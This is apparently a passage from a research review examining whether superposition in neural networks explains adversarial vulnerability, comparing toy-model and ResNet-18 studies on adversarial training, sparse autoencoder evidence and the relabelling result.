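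The transformers' accuracy under attack also suggests that the last layer is not the main source of their vulnerability. In a separate test, perturbations of at most 2/255 reduced accuracy to 11.5% with the tightest bottleneck and 13.8% with the loosest. In the artificial task, however, attacks stopped succeeding once there were as many dimensions as classes. The transformers' remaining vulnerability could come from superposition in earlier layers or from something else. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability, but they have not shown that it is necessary. They expect it to matter most where capacity is limited and say it may be secondary elsewhere.

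Networks outside these experiments also seem to share interference. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong et al., 2026) reports that interventions based on interference patterns shared by two small language models also work on larger models from other families.

### Changing the amount of superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They used the kind of reconstruction network that Elhage and colleagues had studied, with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Making the features sparser increased superposition, and vulnerability mostly rose with it. Conversely, adversarial training made the networks less vulnerable and also reduced superposition. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in an ordinary network as in an adversarially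 trained one.

The amount of superposition did not fully determine vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others. This fits Stevinson and colleagues' finding that the arrangement also determined transfer.

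Gorton and Lewis's evidence from ImageNet ResNet-18s is indirect, because nobody knows the full list of features in a real network. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's values as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. The autoencoders reconstructed the layers of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. However, a layer whose values vary in simpler ways would also be easier to reconstruct, even if its features overlapped just as much. In the last group of layers, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many of these directions as unmodified images did. An attack through interference should do this, but so would other attacks that disturb many features at once. They could not change superposition directly in the ResNet-18s, so only the toy networks show that it affects robustness.

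*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training can have the opposite effect. It also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated the number of features from how evenly activity was spread over the learned directions. In ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced this number by up to half in the early layers but increased it up to fourfold in the deep ones. Across the paper's experiments, adversarial training tended to reduce the number when the task was hard for the size of the network and increase it when the task was easy. That might reconcile the two studies, since ImageNet is much harder than CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18. But because adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition, reduced superposition is unlikely to explain in general why adversarially trained networks align more closely.

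Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained a toy network to reconstruct 100 features, 30 with large values and 70 with values one thirtieth as large. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 small features at each of four sparsity levels, while standard training kept all 100 at two of those levels. The small features were easy to attack. At the highest sparsity level, an active one had a value of about 0.19, while the perturbations had a length of about 0.9. This fits the view that adversarial training filters out brittle features, and explains why it can reduce superposition. However, the network only reconstructed its input, so a "brittle" feature here is one with small values, not one that predicts a label.

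### Superposition and the relabelling result

Gorton and Lewis also suggest that networks can learn the true classes from relabelled adversarial images because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful patterns. They say that superposition could explain transfer too, but they tested neither idea.

The bottleneck task shows how the relabelling explanation could work. If each class direction has length 1 and both layers use the same directions, an attack from class s to class t raises the inputs of class t in proportion to 1 − v_s · v_t and lowers those of class s by the same amount. Each perturbation therefore contains some true evidence for the new label, and with random targets, a new network could learn from it.

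The 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the fixed rule is harder to explain by superposition of robust features. Suppose an input has the value 0.8 for class s and zero for every other class. An attack of length 0.2 leaves at least 0.6 for class s and at most 0.2 for class t. The value for class s is still larger, and it now predicts the shifted label. A new network that can weight the values separately would therefore probably learn the shifted classes and fail on unmodified inputs. To explain the accuracy, the superposed features would have to include brittle ones, which a perturbation can reverse completely.

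Researchers could test this by adding faint but predictive values to the bottleneck task and repeating the fixed-rule experiment with and without them. If new networks learned the true classes only when the faint values were present, superposition could explain how one attack affects many features at once, but the relabelling result would still depend on brittle features in the data.
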